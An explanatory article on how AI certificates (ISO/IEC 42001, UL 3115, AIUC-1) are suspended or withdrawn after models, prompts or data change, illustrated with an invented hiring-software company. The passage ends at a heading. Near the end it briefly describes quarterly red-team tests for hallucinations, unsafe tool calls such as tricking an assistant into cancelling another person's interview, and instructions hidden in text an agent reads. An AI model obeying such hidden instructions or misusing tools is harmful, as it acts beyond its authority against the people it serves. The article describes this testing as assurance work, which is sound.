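# Suspending and withdrawing certificates when certified AI systems change

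## What a certificate covers and how it can be lost

A certificate is a written statement, by a body independent of both maker and buyer, that a product or an organisation's way of working meets stated requirements. Companies hold certificates for food safety, information security, electrical goods and, in the past few years, artificial intelligence. The certifier examines the product or organisation over days or weeks, then issues a certificate that is often valid for three years. An AI system can change a good deal in that time. If it no longer meets the requirements, the certifier can suspend the certificate temporarily or withdraw it permanently. Whether that protects anyone depends on who notices the change, who decides what it means, how long the decision takes and what the holder stands to lose.

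### The parties

Tallis, an invented company, sells a model that ranks job applicants. In January a certification body assesses Tallis and issues a certificate. In March Tallis replaces the model with a version it trained on newer applications, and some applicants who would have ranked near the top in February now rank near the bottom.

Tallis is the certificate holder. The certification body, which Tallis chooses and pays, carries out audits or tests and issues, suspends and withdraws certificates. The customer is a supermarket chain that screens applicants with the model. The regulator is the public authority that enforces hiring law, whatever certificates Tallis has. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that two international standards organisations publish for this field, reserves suspension and withdrawal for the body that issued the certificate. The supermarket and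 the regulator can complain to that body but cannot suspend the certificate themselves.

An accreditation body checks that certification bodies are competent and impartial, and can suspend or withdraw their accreditation. UKAS, the United Kingdom's accreditation body, usually gives a suspended organisation about three months to regain its accreditation, and nine in exceptional cases (*Sanctions*). From July to September 2026, UKAS imposed total suspensions on five organisations, including one certification body, and total withdrawals on two, a testing laboratory and an inspection body.

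ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone, as *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, by the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and ISO, makes clear. National accreditation bodies used to recognise one another's work through the IAF. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) has since taken over that role.

### Three kinds of approval

What the March update means depends on what Tallis obtained in January.

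A management system certificate covers how an organisation works, such as who approves a new model, which tests come first and what happens to complaints. ISO/IEC 42001 is the management system standard for AI. If Tallis followed its own release procedure in March, the certificate stands even if the new model ranks applicants worse than the old one did, because the certificate never covered the model. IAF and ISO make the same point about quality management: ISO 9001 certification does not imply that the product is certified. They add in *Expected Outcomes for Certification to ISO 22000*, on food safety, that a certified company may still have to recall its food.

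Tallis may still have to report the update. Law Insider's *Common use of Certification Changes Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause from the certifier Keyn Certification, whose clients must promptly report significant changes to products or services that may affect the management system. Keyn can respond with a special audit or an unannounced visit. The clause gives examples such as new sites, owners and managers, but a company like Tallis has to judge for itself whether a retrained model is a significant change.

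A product certificate covers a particular product, system or version, so the update can affect it immediately. The US Department of Agriculture's *ISO 17065 Program Checklist* (2019), which the department uses to assess certification bodies, reproduces the international rules for certifying products. Under these rules, the certifier's contract must require the holder to report "without delay" any change that may affect conformity, such as a modification to the product. Tallis would therefore write to its certifier in March. If the certificate names the January version, it does not cover the new model until the certifier extends it. If the certificate names only the product, the new model may still be sold under the January certificate, and the supermarket cannot tell from the document that the certifier tested a different model.

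Certifiers of conventional software could list the parts they had tested and expect each to behave the same way every time. Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications*, argued that this approach does not suit machine learning, and proposed certifying the training data, the training process and the finished model separately. They tried this on a malware detector, checking whether it could withstand disguised malware. The data passed because the check found no poisoned samples. The process failed because it included neither of two hardening techniques. The model failed because it caught none of the disguised malware, when the test required more than 95%. For Tallis, under a scheme of this kind, the March retraining would have made January's findings on the data and the model out of date, but perhaps not those on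 the process.

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, proposes dividing the evidence more finely, using a register that links each test result to the configuration that produced it, including the model, prompts, tools, permissions and data. A change may then have no effect on a result, require a person to review it, or require a retest. Tallis would have to retest the rankings with the new model but could keep its evidence about who may log in. The register is the weak point, because a change to a component will not prompt a review of a result if nobody recorded that the result depended on that component.

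A regulator's permit is a public authority's permission to sell or operate a system. If Tallis needed one, it would have to work out in March whether the permit legally covered the new model, and it could break the law by guessing wrong. Much the same question arises under the EU AI Act, which doesn't require a separate permit for every system. The provider (roughly, the maker) of a high-risk system, such as a hiring tool, must complete a conformity assessment before putting the system on the market and repeat it after a "substantial modification".

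Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, sort changes by that test. If a system keeps learning after its release, retraining that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment does not require a new assessment. A new assessment is required if unplanned retraining affects compliance or if the system's purpose changes, for example if Tallis began to sell the ranking as an automatic decision instead of as advice to a recruiter. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration approves plans for future changes to medical AI on a similar principle.

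### From surveillance audit to withdrawal

Between full assessments, the certifier carries out surveillance audits, which are partial checks that the holder still meets the requirements. For management systems, these audits take place at least once each calendar year, except in recertification years, according to *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), a summary of the rules by the American accreditation body IAS. The first must take place within twelve months of the certification decision, so Tallis's March model could run for ten months before an auditor asks about it. Even then, the auditor may not ask about it, because auditors check only samples.

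Suppose the auditor does ask, and finds that Tallis released the model without the bias test in its own procedure. The auditor then writes up a nonconformity, a recorded failure to meet a requirement, which certifiers usually grade as major or minor. According to IAS, the auditor must cite the requirement and the evidence but may not suggest the cause or the remedy. Tallis has to work those out within a set time, and the certifier checks that the correction was effective. A nonconformity does not by itself invalidate the certificate. The supermarket may well not hear about it, because the rules in the USDA checklist require product certifiers to keep most of what they learn about a client confidential.

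Suspension is a temporary loss of the certificate's validity. The certifier decides on it. At SGS, a large certification company, a committee can suspend product certificates under the company's *Procedure for the Suspension and Withdrawal of Certificate of Conformity* (2021). Brand Compliance, a Dutch certifier, publishes each suspension on its website and forbids the holder to use the certificate or its logos until the holder has fixed the problem. Its grounds for suspension include neglected nonconformities, failure to schedule a surveillance audit, late payment and harm to Brand Compliance's reputation. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a holder may also ask for a suspension, and a certifier may suspend certificates because it has temporarily stopped doing that type of assessment. A customer who learns of a suspension at Tallis therefore cannot conclude that the model has got worse.

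After a suspension, the certifier may restore the certificate or reduce its scope to whatever still conforms. Tallis might keep its certificate for the payroll software but lose it for the hiring model. Another certifier's procedure, ALS's *Certification Suspension or Withdrawal or Scope Reduction*, treats the certification as invalid for everything outside the new scope statement. Tallis can still truthfully call itself certified, so customers have to read that statement to see what the certificate covers.

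Withdrawal, or revocation, permanently cancels the certificate. Brand Compliance may withdraw a certificate when the holder cannot or will not meet the requirements in time, and the holder must then return it and stop claiming to hold it. ALS instructs the holder to inform its interested parties, so Tallis would have to tell the supermarket.

A certificate also expires on its end date unless the holder has renewed it, even if nobody has found a fault.

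### Four sources of drift

In the broad sense, drift is any change to the model, its surroundings or its use after the assessment that alters how far the system meets the standard. Engineers often use the word only for a statistical shift in incoming data, as Ferrario and Hatherley do. The broad sense also includes changes that are much easier to notice.

Tallis's own update is the easiest change to detect, because Tallis makes it deliberately and can report it. Its customers may still not understand the update's effects. Ferrario and Hatherley discuss "update opacity", in which expert users cannot explain why a new version gives a different answer to the same input. They point out that many updates that cause this need no new assessment under the AI Act.

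A supplier can also change a component that Tallis's product may depend on, such as another company's language model or a software library that other people maintain. Such a change can force a reassessment under the Act, depending on its effect. The supplier has no contract with Tallis's certifier, so the duty to report falls on Tallis, which can pass on only what the supplier tells it or what it finds in its own tests.

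The data or the users can change while the model stays the same. For example, applicants might start writing their applications with chatbots, or the supermarket might start hiring drivers with a model that Tallis built for hiring shop staff. In either case, Tallis has no new version to report. It can compare incoming data with the training data and set an alarm for when the difference passes a threshold, but Ferrario and Hatherley warn that fixed thresholds often work badly where conditions keep changing.

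Several of these changes can happen at once. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a hospital that uses an AI system to sort emergency patients. An outbreak of respiratory disease hits older patients hardest, and the hospital's patients no longer resemble those in the model's training data. The provider retrains the model overnight for about a month and adds fairness constraints, while the hospital's engineers make changes without the provider's oversight. The system's accuracy holds steady. The provider insists that it is still the same system, but many clinicians want a full reassessment.

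Twelve institutions in the country have licences for it. Ferrario argues that the AI Act has no test of its own for deciding when two copies in use at the same time count as one system, so it is unclear how far a finding at this hospital would apply to the others.

Finally, a company can lose its certificate because the standard changes, even if its system does not. ISO published a new edition of ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, in October 2022. IAF's *Transition Requirements for ISO/IEC 27001:2022* (2023) gave certificate holders three years to move to it and required all certificates under the old edition to expire or be withdrawn by 31 October 2025. A company that missed the date lost its certificate even if it had changed nothing and failed no audit. The revision itself was modest, since only 11 of the 93 security controls in the companion standard were new, and checking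 the transition could add as little as half a day to a recertification audit.

### What the holder loses

According to the ISO/IEC vocabulary, a certificate does not by itself provide a contractual or other legal guarantee. Losing one harms the holder to the extent that other people have made things conditional on having it.

They have often done so by contract. The holder's agreement with the certifier is legally enforceable, and the rules in the USDA checklist require the holder to stop all advertising that mentions the certificate once the certifier suspends or withdraws it. The supermarket's contract might go further and let the supermarket leave if Tallis loses the certificate. SGS's *Last Chance to Transition to ISO/IEC 27001:2022* (2025) warned holders who missed the October deadline of lost business, contractual trouble and fines, but SGS sells the audits and so has an interest in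 the warning.

Buyers also use certificates to decide who may bid for work, and IAF and ISO list the right to tender among the common uses of ISO 9001. A company whose certificate is suspended for a few weeks can therefore miss out on a contract of several years if the tender closes during the suspension.

Losing a certificate has more serious consequences where the law requires approval before sale. According to ISO, certification is a legal requirement in some industries, and the AI Act requires high-risk systems to undergo a conformity assessment before they enter the market. Losing permission to operate is more serious still because it affects systems already in use. A company that loses its permit for driverless cars, for example, has to stop running them without a driver. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes requiring this kind of permission for high-risk AI in general. It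 could be revoked after an incident or a change beyond the approved scope, or because regulators had revised their thresholds.

If Tallis's January certificate is voluntary, withdrawing it has more limited effects. Tallis takes the logo off its website and perhaps loses some customers. Unless the supermarket chain's contract mentions the certificate, the chain can keep using the March model to rank applicants.

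## ISO/IEC 42001 certificates: audits, suspension and withdrawal

Suppose the certificate Tallis obtained in January was for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, a companion standard for certifiers, defines an AI management system as the elements of an organisation that set policies and objectives for providing, developing or using AI, and the processes for achieving them (ISO/IEC, 2025). These processes cover risk, data quality, security, ethics and how the organisation validates its algorithms.

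The AIQI Consortium, an industry group, explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* that a company may certify a single department. Tallis, for example, could have certified the team that builds the hiring model and left out the team that advises supermarkets on how to use it. The consortium adds that a company that is not yet fully operational may qualify if it can show that its procedures are in place.

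Auditdata, a company in Copenhagen, publishes its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate (Auditdata, 2026). The scope is the use of AI to support software development, consulting and internal processes, in accordance with version 02 of the company's statement of applicability, which lists the standard's controls that the company applies. The scope names no model, so it would still be accurate if Auditdata gave its developers a different AI tool. The certificate also states that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services.

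ISO/IEC 42006 requires that statement on every such certificate. The requirement appears in *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, an April 2026 checklist for assessing certifiers from the Indian accreditation body NABCB. The checklist reproduces most of ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifying management systems, along with the additions for AI. A certifier of AI products may take a company's management system certificate into account to avoid repeating tests, but the product needs its own certificate.

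### The three-year cycle

The initial audit has two stages. At stage 1 the certifier reviews Tallis's documents, including its AI policy and risk assessment, and judges whether the company is ready for stage 2. At stage 2 the auditors check that Tallis follows its own policies and procedures. If Tallis's procedure requires a bias test before each release, they look for evidence of those tests. If it doesn't, Tallis can skip the test without breaking its procedure, and to object, the auditors would have to argue that Tallis had failed to identify a control that its own risk assessment called for.

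A certificate lasts three years from the day the certifier decides to issue it. The certifier carries out surveillance audits in the first and second years and a recertification audit in the third, before the certificate expires. Auditdata's auditors finished on site on 2 April 2026 and the certifier made its decision on 9 April, so the first surveillance audit is due by 9 April 2027. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, announced its certificate in November 2024, covering four services, including Amazon Bedrock. It completed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings.

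After the first surveillance audit, the rule is based on calendar years instead of months. For a certificate issued in November 2026, audits in March 2027 and October 2028 would satisfy it, although they are 19 months apart. In exceptional circumstances, IAF has let certifiers postpone the first surveillance audit by up to six months, to 18 months in total. If a certifier could not carry out any surveillance in that time, it had to suspend the certificate, and the holder then needed at least a new stage 2 audit to get it back.

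Surveillance audits take place on site, on dates the certifier must agree with Tallis in advance. The auditors must look at Tallis's internal audits and management reviews, complaint handling, response to earlier nonconformities, progress towards its objectives, day-to-day controls and use of the certification mark. They must also review "any changes", which would include the March model. At the closing meeting, the auditors must tell Tallis that they examined only a sample.

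The recertification audit covers the whole system and reviews the surveillance reports from the previous three years. Tallis must pass it before the certificate expires.

A certifier can also audit between these dates, at short notice or unannounced, to investigate a complaint, respond to a change or follow up on a suspended client. It must tell clients in advance under what conditions it does this, and it must choose the auditors with extra care because the client cannot object to them. A short-notice audit is the only part of the cycle that could bring an auditor to Tallis within weeks of the March release, but somebody has to prompt it. Tallis might report the change, or an applicant might complain to the certifier if they know that a model did the ranking and which company certified its maker.

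### Whether auditors test the model

None of the ISO/IEC 42006 clauses in NABCB's checklist requires an auditor to test a model. The general rules list interviews, observation and the review of documents and records as ways to gather evidence. The list is not exhaustive, so an auditor may ask to watch Tallis run its bias test on the current model. The AIQI Consortium notes that technical experts may help auditors judge such results. But an auditor may also pick the March release from Tallis's log, ask who approved it and read the test report. If the report exists and the figures meet Tallis's own threshold, the auditor does not have to repeat the test.

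ISO/IEC 42006 makes surveillance more specific to AI. The certifier must adapt its surveillance programme to the risks and effects of the client's AI systems and justify the programme it chooses. It must also consider how changes in the client's organisation have affected the management system, and review the complaints and appeals it has received. Its report must list significant changes since the last audit and identify the current version of the statement of applicability.

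Because a certifier must adapt the audit programme, it has grounds to visit a company that retrains its models every week more often than one that retrains them every other year. However, NABCB's checklist contains no formula that ties the number of audits to the number of releases. A certifier that insists on three visits a year also has to charge for them, and the client can switch to a certifier that requires only one.

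Before the certification audit, the certifier must ask whether the client will withhold any confidential material, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier concludes that it cannot audit the system adequately without that material, the audit cannot take place until the client arranges access.

Each auditor must also have worked full-time for at least four years in information technology or data protection, including at least one year related to AI, and have completed at least 24 hours of training. The team as a whole must understand machine learning and be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people back to the responsible part of the management system. If rejected applicants complained about the March model, for example, the auditors could start from the harm and work back to the missing test. People with this background are still scarce. For up to two years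 after 2025, the standard's year of publication, lead auditors may count three information security audits in place of three AI audits.

Even an auditor who wanted to test the March model would have no agreed criteria for doing so. According to the AIQI Consortium, no widely adopted standard fully addresses whether a model's performance stays consistent when a company retrains it. The consortium recommends documentation and continuous monitoring. In practice, the auditor has to judge the model against limits that Tallis set for itself, and a company can meet its own limits more easily if it sets them loosely.

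### Clause 9.6.5: suspension, restoration and withdrawal

Suppose the surveillance auditor finds that Tallis skipped its bias test for the March model and the four releases after it, and grades this as a major nonconformity. The audit team leader must then report the finding to the certifier, and competent staff who did not take part in the audit must review whether Tallis can keep its certificate.

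If the auditor had graded the same finding as minor, the certifier could have maintained the certificate based on the team leader's positive conclusion, without a second review. The certifier must monitor its auditors' reports in general, which may catch a lenient grade. Still, much depends on the auditor's grade, which is often given after a day with the client's staff.

Clause 9.6.5 of ISO/IEC 17021-1 governs what happens next. It requires the certifier to have a written procedure, and it gives three examples of cases in which the certifier must suspend:

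- The management system has persistently or seriously failed to meet the requirements, including those on its effectiveness.
- The holder does not allow surveillance or recertification audits as often as the rules require.
- The holder has asked for a suspension.

Five skipped tests seem like a persistent failure, and a single skipped test might be a serious one if the model went on to reject thousands of people. The clause sets no threshold for "persistent" or "serious", so two certifiers could reach different decisions on the same facts. A bad model also doesn't automatically lead to suspension if Tallis followed its own procedures. The reviewers would have to conclude that the management system was ineffective, which is harder to show than a missing document.

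TUV USA's *Suspension Withdrawal and Changes on Certification*, one American certifier's procedure, describes the letter that tells a holder its certificate is temporarily invalid. In the letter, TUV USA gives the reason for the suspension and the actions needed to end it, and asks the holder to remove every reference to the certificate from its website until the suspension ends. Clause 9.6.5 does not require the holder to stop using or selling anything.

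The certifier must restore the certificate once Tallis has resolved the issue. It has to verify the correction of a major nonconformity before it decides, but for a minor one it only needs to accept the holder's plan. Tallis would probably have to run the missing tests and show that its release process now blocks an untested model, but it would not have to go back to the January model.

If Tallis fails to resolve the issue in the time the certifier allows, the certifier must withdraw the certificate or reduce its scope. It reduces the scope when the failure affects only parts of Tallis's work, and Tallis must then amend any advertising that mentions the certificate. According to a note to the clause, a suspension would not exceed six months in most cases. Notes in ISO standards are only guidance, but TUV USA has made six months a fixed limit. If it has no objective evidence by then that the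 holder has completed the required actions, it withdraws the certificate immediately.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets no general deadline for correcting a nonconformity. The auditors and the client agree at the closing meeting how soon the client must respond, and the certifier sets the time for the correction itself. The standard sets time limits at some other points in the certification cycle.

| Point in the cycle | Time limit | If the holder misses it |
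|---|---|---|
| Major nonconformity at the initial audit | Certifier verifies the correction within 6 months of the end of stage 2 | Another stage 2 audit before certification |
| Nonconformity at a surveillance audit | Set by the certifier | Possible suspension |
| Suspension | Set by the certifier, in most cases no more than 6 months | Withdrawal or reduced scope |
| Major nonconformity at recertification | Before the certificate expires | The certificate lapses |
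| Recertification unfinished at expiry | 6 more months to complete it | At least a new stage 2 audit |

For Tallis, withdrawal could come 17 months after the model's release. If it released the model in March, the surveillance audit could be the following January. The certifier could then suspend the certificate in February, allow six months, and withdraw it in August. The certificate would be fully valid for the first 11 of those 17 months.

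Tallis can appeal, but only to the certifier that suspended its certificate. The people who handle the appeal must not have carried out the audit or made the decision, and under ISO/IEC 42006 they need the same kind of AI knowledge as those who review audit reports. The certifier must acknowledge the appeal, report progress and give the result, and it may not discriminate against Tallis for appealing. The clauses on appeals contain no deadline and no rule on whether the suspension stays in force during the appeal. The certificate's status during that time could matter more to Tallis than the outcome if a customer is about to choose a supplier.

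### One model replacement under UL's terms

ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the kind of reporting duty found in Keyn's contract. Like the contract, it does not include replacing a model among its examples of changes to report. A certifier can ask for more, as the American testing and certification company UL Solutions does in its *Service Terms* for AI management systems, dated 1 July 2026.

UL's terms require customers to promptly report any change to the management system, or to the AI systems within its scope, that could affect their ability to conform. Customers must report material changes before deploying them. The terms list changes to models, algorithms and parameters; to training, validation and production data; to the system's purpose and operating environment; and to important outside suppliers.

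The entry on production data is hard to apply because the data a system receives in use can change without a deployment. Tallis cannot give advance notice of such a change or of a supplier's unannounced update.

The terms do not define "material" either. UL's separate programme requirements, which prevail where the two conflict, may define it. Without a definition, a company that retrains its model every night has to decide for itself which updates to report to UL.

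Replacing the January model is an easier case because both the model and its training data change. Suppose Tallis is ready to release the new version in March. UL requires Tallis to have a documented procedure for managing changes and assessing their impact, so Tallis first follows that procedure, including the bias test, and then notifies UL.

UL decides at its sole discretion how to respond to the change. It may do nothing, impose conditions, carry out further assessment or surveillance, or suspend the certificate. If UL wants a further assessment, it notifies Tallis and gives it the opportunity to authorise the additional work. The terms set no deadline for UL's response and do not oblige Tallis to wait for it, so Tallis could release the model the day after sending the notice.

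If UL is satisfied, the certificate continues. If UL decides that the change caused a nonconformity, the certificate "will no longer be valid", and Tallis must immediately stop using or referring to it. The same applies if Tallis fails to give the required notice, even if the new model is better than the old one and has passed every test.

As written, this is stricter than clause 9.6.5, which gives a suspended holder time to correct the problem. UL can also choose to suspend a certificate, but its terms allow no time for correction if the certificate ceases to be valid. UL does not explain how this fits with the review that ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires before a certifier withdraws a certificate.

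The rule works less well in practice when a company doesn't report a change. If Tallis releases the March model without telling UL, the certificate becomes invalid under the contract, but only Tallis knows about the release. UL has no reason to change the certificate's status, and the supermarket still sees a valid certificate. UL may find out at the next surveillance audit, which it schedules annually, or more often if the risk or a material change calls for it. It may also inspect unannounced. The penalty might deter a company that expects someone to check later, for instance in a lawsuit, because the release log would show how long it had advertised an invalid certificate.

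Even if Tallis does everything correctly, its certificate does not cover the new model. UL's terms state that certification to ISO/IEC 42001 is not an approval, endorsement or guarantee of any specific AI system, and that the results apply only to the time and scope of the assessment. UL also limits its liability to the fees the customer paid. UL requires notice about individual models even though it certifies none of them under these terms (its product certificate is a separate service). The notice is useful because how Tallis handles a replacement shows whether its procedures work. If the test report is dated two days after the release, for example, UL can see a possible fault in Tallis's management system without running the model.

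### Numbers and registers

ISO's annual survey of certificates first covered ISO/IEC 42001 in its 2025 edition, according to *ISO Survey 2025*, which Global ACI, the IAF's successor, published in October 2026. The surveyed standards had more than 3.28 million valid certificates in total at the end of 2025, including 1,611,729 for ISO 9001.

Companies in the market estimate that hundreds of organisations hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. NovelVista, which sells training, cites industry compilations that put the number at about 350 worldwide by mid-2026. In LiveNews.co.nz's *Among the Giants* (2026), a press release, the Malaysian technology company Aventra Group says it is one of fewer than 400 certified organisations. Aventra gives no source and had a reason to prefer a low number, since it was presenting its own certificate as rare. Neither figure is official. If they are roughly right, there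 are about 4,000 ISO 9001 certificates for every ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Meanwhile, 20% of enterprises in the European Union used AI in 2025, according to *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page by the Estonian standards body EVS.

The certifiers are new to this work too. BSI, a large British certifier, obtained its third accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in March 2026, from the American accreditation body ANAB (BSI, 2026). *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that in September an Australian company became one of only four certifiers accredited for the standard by the joint accreditation body of Australia and New Zealand. AWS, an early certificate holder, will not complete a three-year certification cycle until late 2027.

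A general web search in late 2026 found no published case of a certifier suspending or withdrawing an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, over a changed AI system or for any other reason. The search did not cover news archives or the entries in certificate registers, so it may have missed cases. There may also have been few occasions to suspend or withdraw a certificate, since only a few hundred exist and most are probably less than two years old. The absence of published cases is therefore poor evidence that certified companies are keeping to the standard or that certifiers are lax.

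The largest public register is IAF CertSearch, an online database of accredited management system certificates. *IAF Mandatory Document 28 Drives Upload of Over 2.5 Million Certifications* (Johnston, 2025) reported that it held more than 2.55 million certifications from 2,335 certifiers by January 2025. Certifiers uploaded more than 1.4 million of these during the 12 months they had to prepare for a new rule that made uploading compulsory.

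That IAF (2023) rule requires certifiers to record whether each certificate is active, suspended or withdrawn. They must update the data at least monthly and keep the status on the database for at least three years after the decision. IAF CertSearch's *Certification Status* lists eight possible values, which also include "expired", "cancelled" and "inactive".

A customer with a paid subscription can put a supplier's certificate on a watch list and receive what IAF calls real-time alerts when its status changes. However, an alert can't go out until the certifier updates the database. If a certifier suspends Tallis on 2 March and next updates the database on 31 March, the supermarket hears about it four weeks late. A suspension that begins and ends between two updates might never appear.

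Certifiers do not have to upload the reason for a suspension, so a company that asked for a pause during a merger can look the same in the database as one that released five untested models. Certifiers' own public registers can also omit the reason. Quality Austria Central Asia's *Client Directory Profile* lists the ISO 9001 certificate of an Indian assembler of railway gearboxes as "Suspended" and that of a maker of machined parts as "Withdrawn", without explaining either. The American accreditation body ANAB does publish a reason when it suspends a certifier, though the reason is often just "Voluntary".

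This makes it hard to learn from older ISO schemes why companies lose their certificates. Certifiers such as Brand Compliance publish the grounds on which they may suspend a certificate, but these lists do not show how often each ground applies, and the registers lack the data to work it out.

Some certificates may be missing from the database altogether, so a supermarket that cannot find a German supplier's AI certificate there cannot tell whether the supplier ever had one. Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, announced in *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* that it does not enforce the uploading rule. It considers that certifiers would breach their duty of confidentiality if they sent certificate data to the database without the client's written consent. It also rates several kinds of certification, including ISO/IEC 42001, as particularly sensitive.

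ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers to give the status of a particular certificate on request, although a client can have access limited in exceptional cases, for example for security reasons. In Germany, DAkkS expects the certifier to establish first that the person asking has a legitimate interest. A supermarket that uses the certified company's model to choose its staff would presumably qualify, but a rejected job applicant might have to argue that their interest is legitimate.

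## Certificates for a single AI product or agent: UL and AIUC-1

Two newer schemes certify the AI product itself, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not. UL Solutions certifies AI management systems and also sells an AI safety certificate for software and other digital products. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that launched publicly in July 2025, certifies AI agents against its own standard, AIUC-1. An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions, such as issuing a refund.

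Suppose Tallis has a second product, an assistant that answers applicants' questions and books their interviews. It runs on another company's language model. Tallis edits the prompt (the written instructions the model receives before each conversation) every Monday and switches to a newer model every quarter.

### UL's AI safety certificate

UL Solutions tests AI products against UL 3115, a set of requirements it published on 31 October 2025. The requirements cover robustness, reliability, transparency, privacy and fairness, among other things. Under the certificate's terms, dated 20 February 2026, UL Solutions alone decides which requirements apply to a product, and may write new ones if none exist. It can review code and documents and ask to see the product perform.

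If the assistant passes, the certificate is valid for three years. It covers only the assistant, so a recruitment website that built the assistant into its own service could not claim that UL had certified the service.

UL schedules surveillance once a year, for a separate fee, to confirm that Tallis has adequate processes for keeping the product in conformity. UL can ask for another demonstration and inspect without warning, but the terms do not require it to repeat the original tests. An annual audit could therefore look much like an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, with the auditor reading Tallis's test reports instead of questioning the assistant.

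Between audits, UL depends on what Tallis reports. Tallis must write to UL promptly if it notifies a government agency of a possible hazard, if it learns that the product could create a substantial hazard to users, or if the product stops meeting its specifications or UL's requirements. Tallis must also record every complaint, but UL sees those records only if it asks for them.

### Reporting every change

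The terms require Tallis to notify UL "whenever a change is made to the Product". They also require notice of other changes that may affect conformity, such as a new owner or development site. As under its management system terms, UL then decides whether to assess the change further, and the certificate becomes invalid if Tallis fails to give notice or UL finds that the change does not comply.

Unlike those terms, the product terms do not limit the reporting duty to changes that could affect conformity. Read literally, they require Tallis to report a corrected spelling mistake in the prompt as well as a new model.

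Over three years Tallis would edit the prompt about 156 times and replace the model 12 times, so it could owe UL 168 notices. If its staff remember to report 99 of every 100 changes, the chance that they miss none in those three years is about 18%. Most companies that update their products this often would probably break the rule at some point, and UL might never find out.

Here too, UL has no deadline for deciding and Tallis does not have to wait. If UL takes three weeks to decide on a prompt, Tallis will have replaced it before UL answers. However, the terms forbid Tallis to use the UL mark on a product that deviates from the description UL has on file. If the file reproduces the prompt word for word, Tallis would have to take the mark off its website every Monday. A looser description would avoid this, but customers would learn less from it about what UL tested.

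UL could make the rule workable by deciding that routine prompt edits need no assessment, as the terms allow, though Tallis would still have to send the notices. The quarterly model replacements are harder to exempt, since a new model can change every answer the assistant gives. UL might ask for four extra assessments a year, and Tallis would have to authorise each one. The terms do not cover what happens if Tallis declines, but it probably could not keep the certificate.

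### Grounds for withdrawal

UL's terms list eight grounds on which it will withdraw a certificate before the three years are up.

| Ground | How it might arise at Tallis |
|---|---|
| The customer does not comply with UL's requirements or with its agreement with UL | The assistant starts to fail a reliability requirement |
| The services or the agreement end for any reason | Tallis ends the contract to save money |
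| Production ends, or the customer modifies the product without notifying UL | Tallis forgets to report one Monday's prompt |
| The customer misuses the UL mark | Tallis puts the mark on its uncertified payroll software |
| The customer does not successfully complete a surveillance audit | Tallis cannot show how it tests new models |
| The requirements UL used are no longer valid | UL replaces UL 3115 with a new edition |
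| The customer obstructs the scheme or fails to act on misuse of a certificate | A reseller advertises a false certificate and Tallis ignores it |
| The customer asks for withdrawal | Tallis no longer wants the certificate |

The second ground is broad because either side may terminate the order on 30 days' written notice, so UL could apparently end a certificate without finding anything wrong with the product. If UL revises its requirements, it sets the date by which Tallis must stop using the certificate, and may offer another assessment against the new version.

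The terms mention suspension only once, to require the customer to stop using a suspended certificate and any advertising that refers to it. They set no grounds for suspension, no maximum length and no procedure for lifting it. They also don't give Tallis time to correct a failed audit or a right of appeal. UL's general services agreement also applies and may fill some of these gaps. The product terms don't commit UL to publishing a withdrawal or require Tallis to tell the supermarket about one.

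UL Solutions (2026) announced its first two certificates under UL 3115 on 12 March 2026. One went to an energy management system from Qcells and the other to Omniconn Platform 4.0, which manages smart buildings. It is unclear how many UL has issued since, or whether it has suspended any. If surveillance is annual, the first two products are not due for it until about March 2027, so probably no product has lost its certificate by failing a surveillance audit yet.

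### AIUC-1 and its quarterly tests

Auditors accredited by AIUC assess the company's controls, while AIUC runs the recurring technical tests and issues the certificate after reviewing the results. AIUC described this arrangement in its *Response to Consultation*, which it sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. BSI, for example, only audits operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Auditors also review production code, configuration and logs, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm provisionally accredited to do the audits.

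An AIUC-1 certificate is valid for twelve months and usually covers specific products, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from Fin, which sells a customer service agent. Getting one takes roughly four to ten weeks. Fin says agents that score job candidates can qualify, so Tallis could apply for its hiring model as well as its assistant.

The release of AIUC-1 dated 15 July 2026 requires outside experts to test an agent at least every three months for:

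- harmful outputs, such as offensive or biased answers
- answers outside the agent's intended scope
- other high-risk outputs that the company has identified for that agent
- hallucinations, which are false statements the agent has made up
- unsafe tool calls, in which the agent uses other software to do something it has no authority to do.

In the last test, an applicant might try to persuade the assistant to cancel somebody else's interview. The standard also calls for quarterly attacks on the agent's security, including instructions hidden in the text it reads. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) counts more than 5,000 test scenarios but notes that many are variations on the same kinds of attack. The relevant figure for Tallis is the number that involve booking interviews.

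These tests examine the agent's behaviour, which UL's annual surveillance may not do, and they happen more often. Even so, Tallis would edit the prompt 13 times and replace the model once between tests. If it replaced the model the day after each test, AIUC would test each model only the day before Tallis retired it.

In the meantime, the standard relies on Tallis's own controls. Tallis must document which changes need formal approval and name a person responsible for each. AIUC's examples include the choice of model, material changes to the prompt, the removal of a safeguard, and any change that moves test performance by 10% in either direction. Tallis must run its own tests before deploying any of these changes. A routine Monday edit might need no approval, but Tallis would have to test it anyway to know whether it had moved performance by 10%.

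AIUC-1 does not require a company to tell AIUC about a change, though the company's contract with AIUC may. AIUC tests every quarter and leaves the company to decide which changes matter. UL asks companies to report every change but may test nothing for a year.

### A standard that changes every quarter

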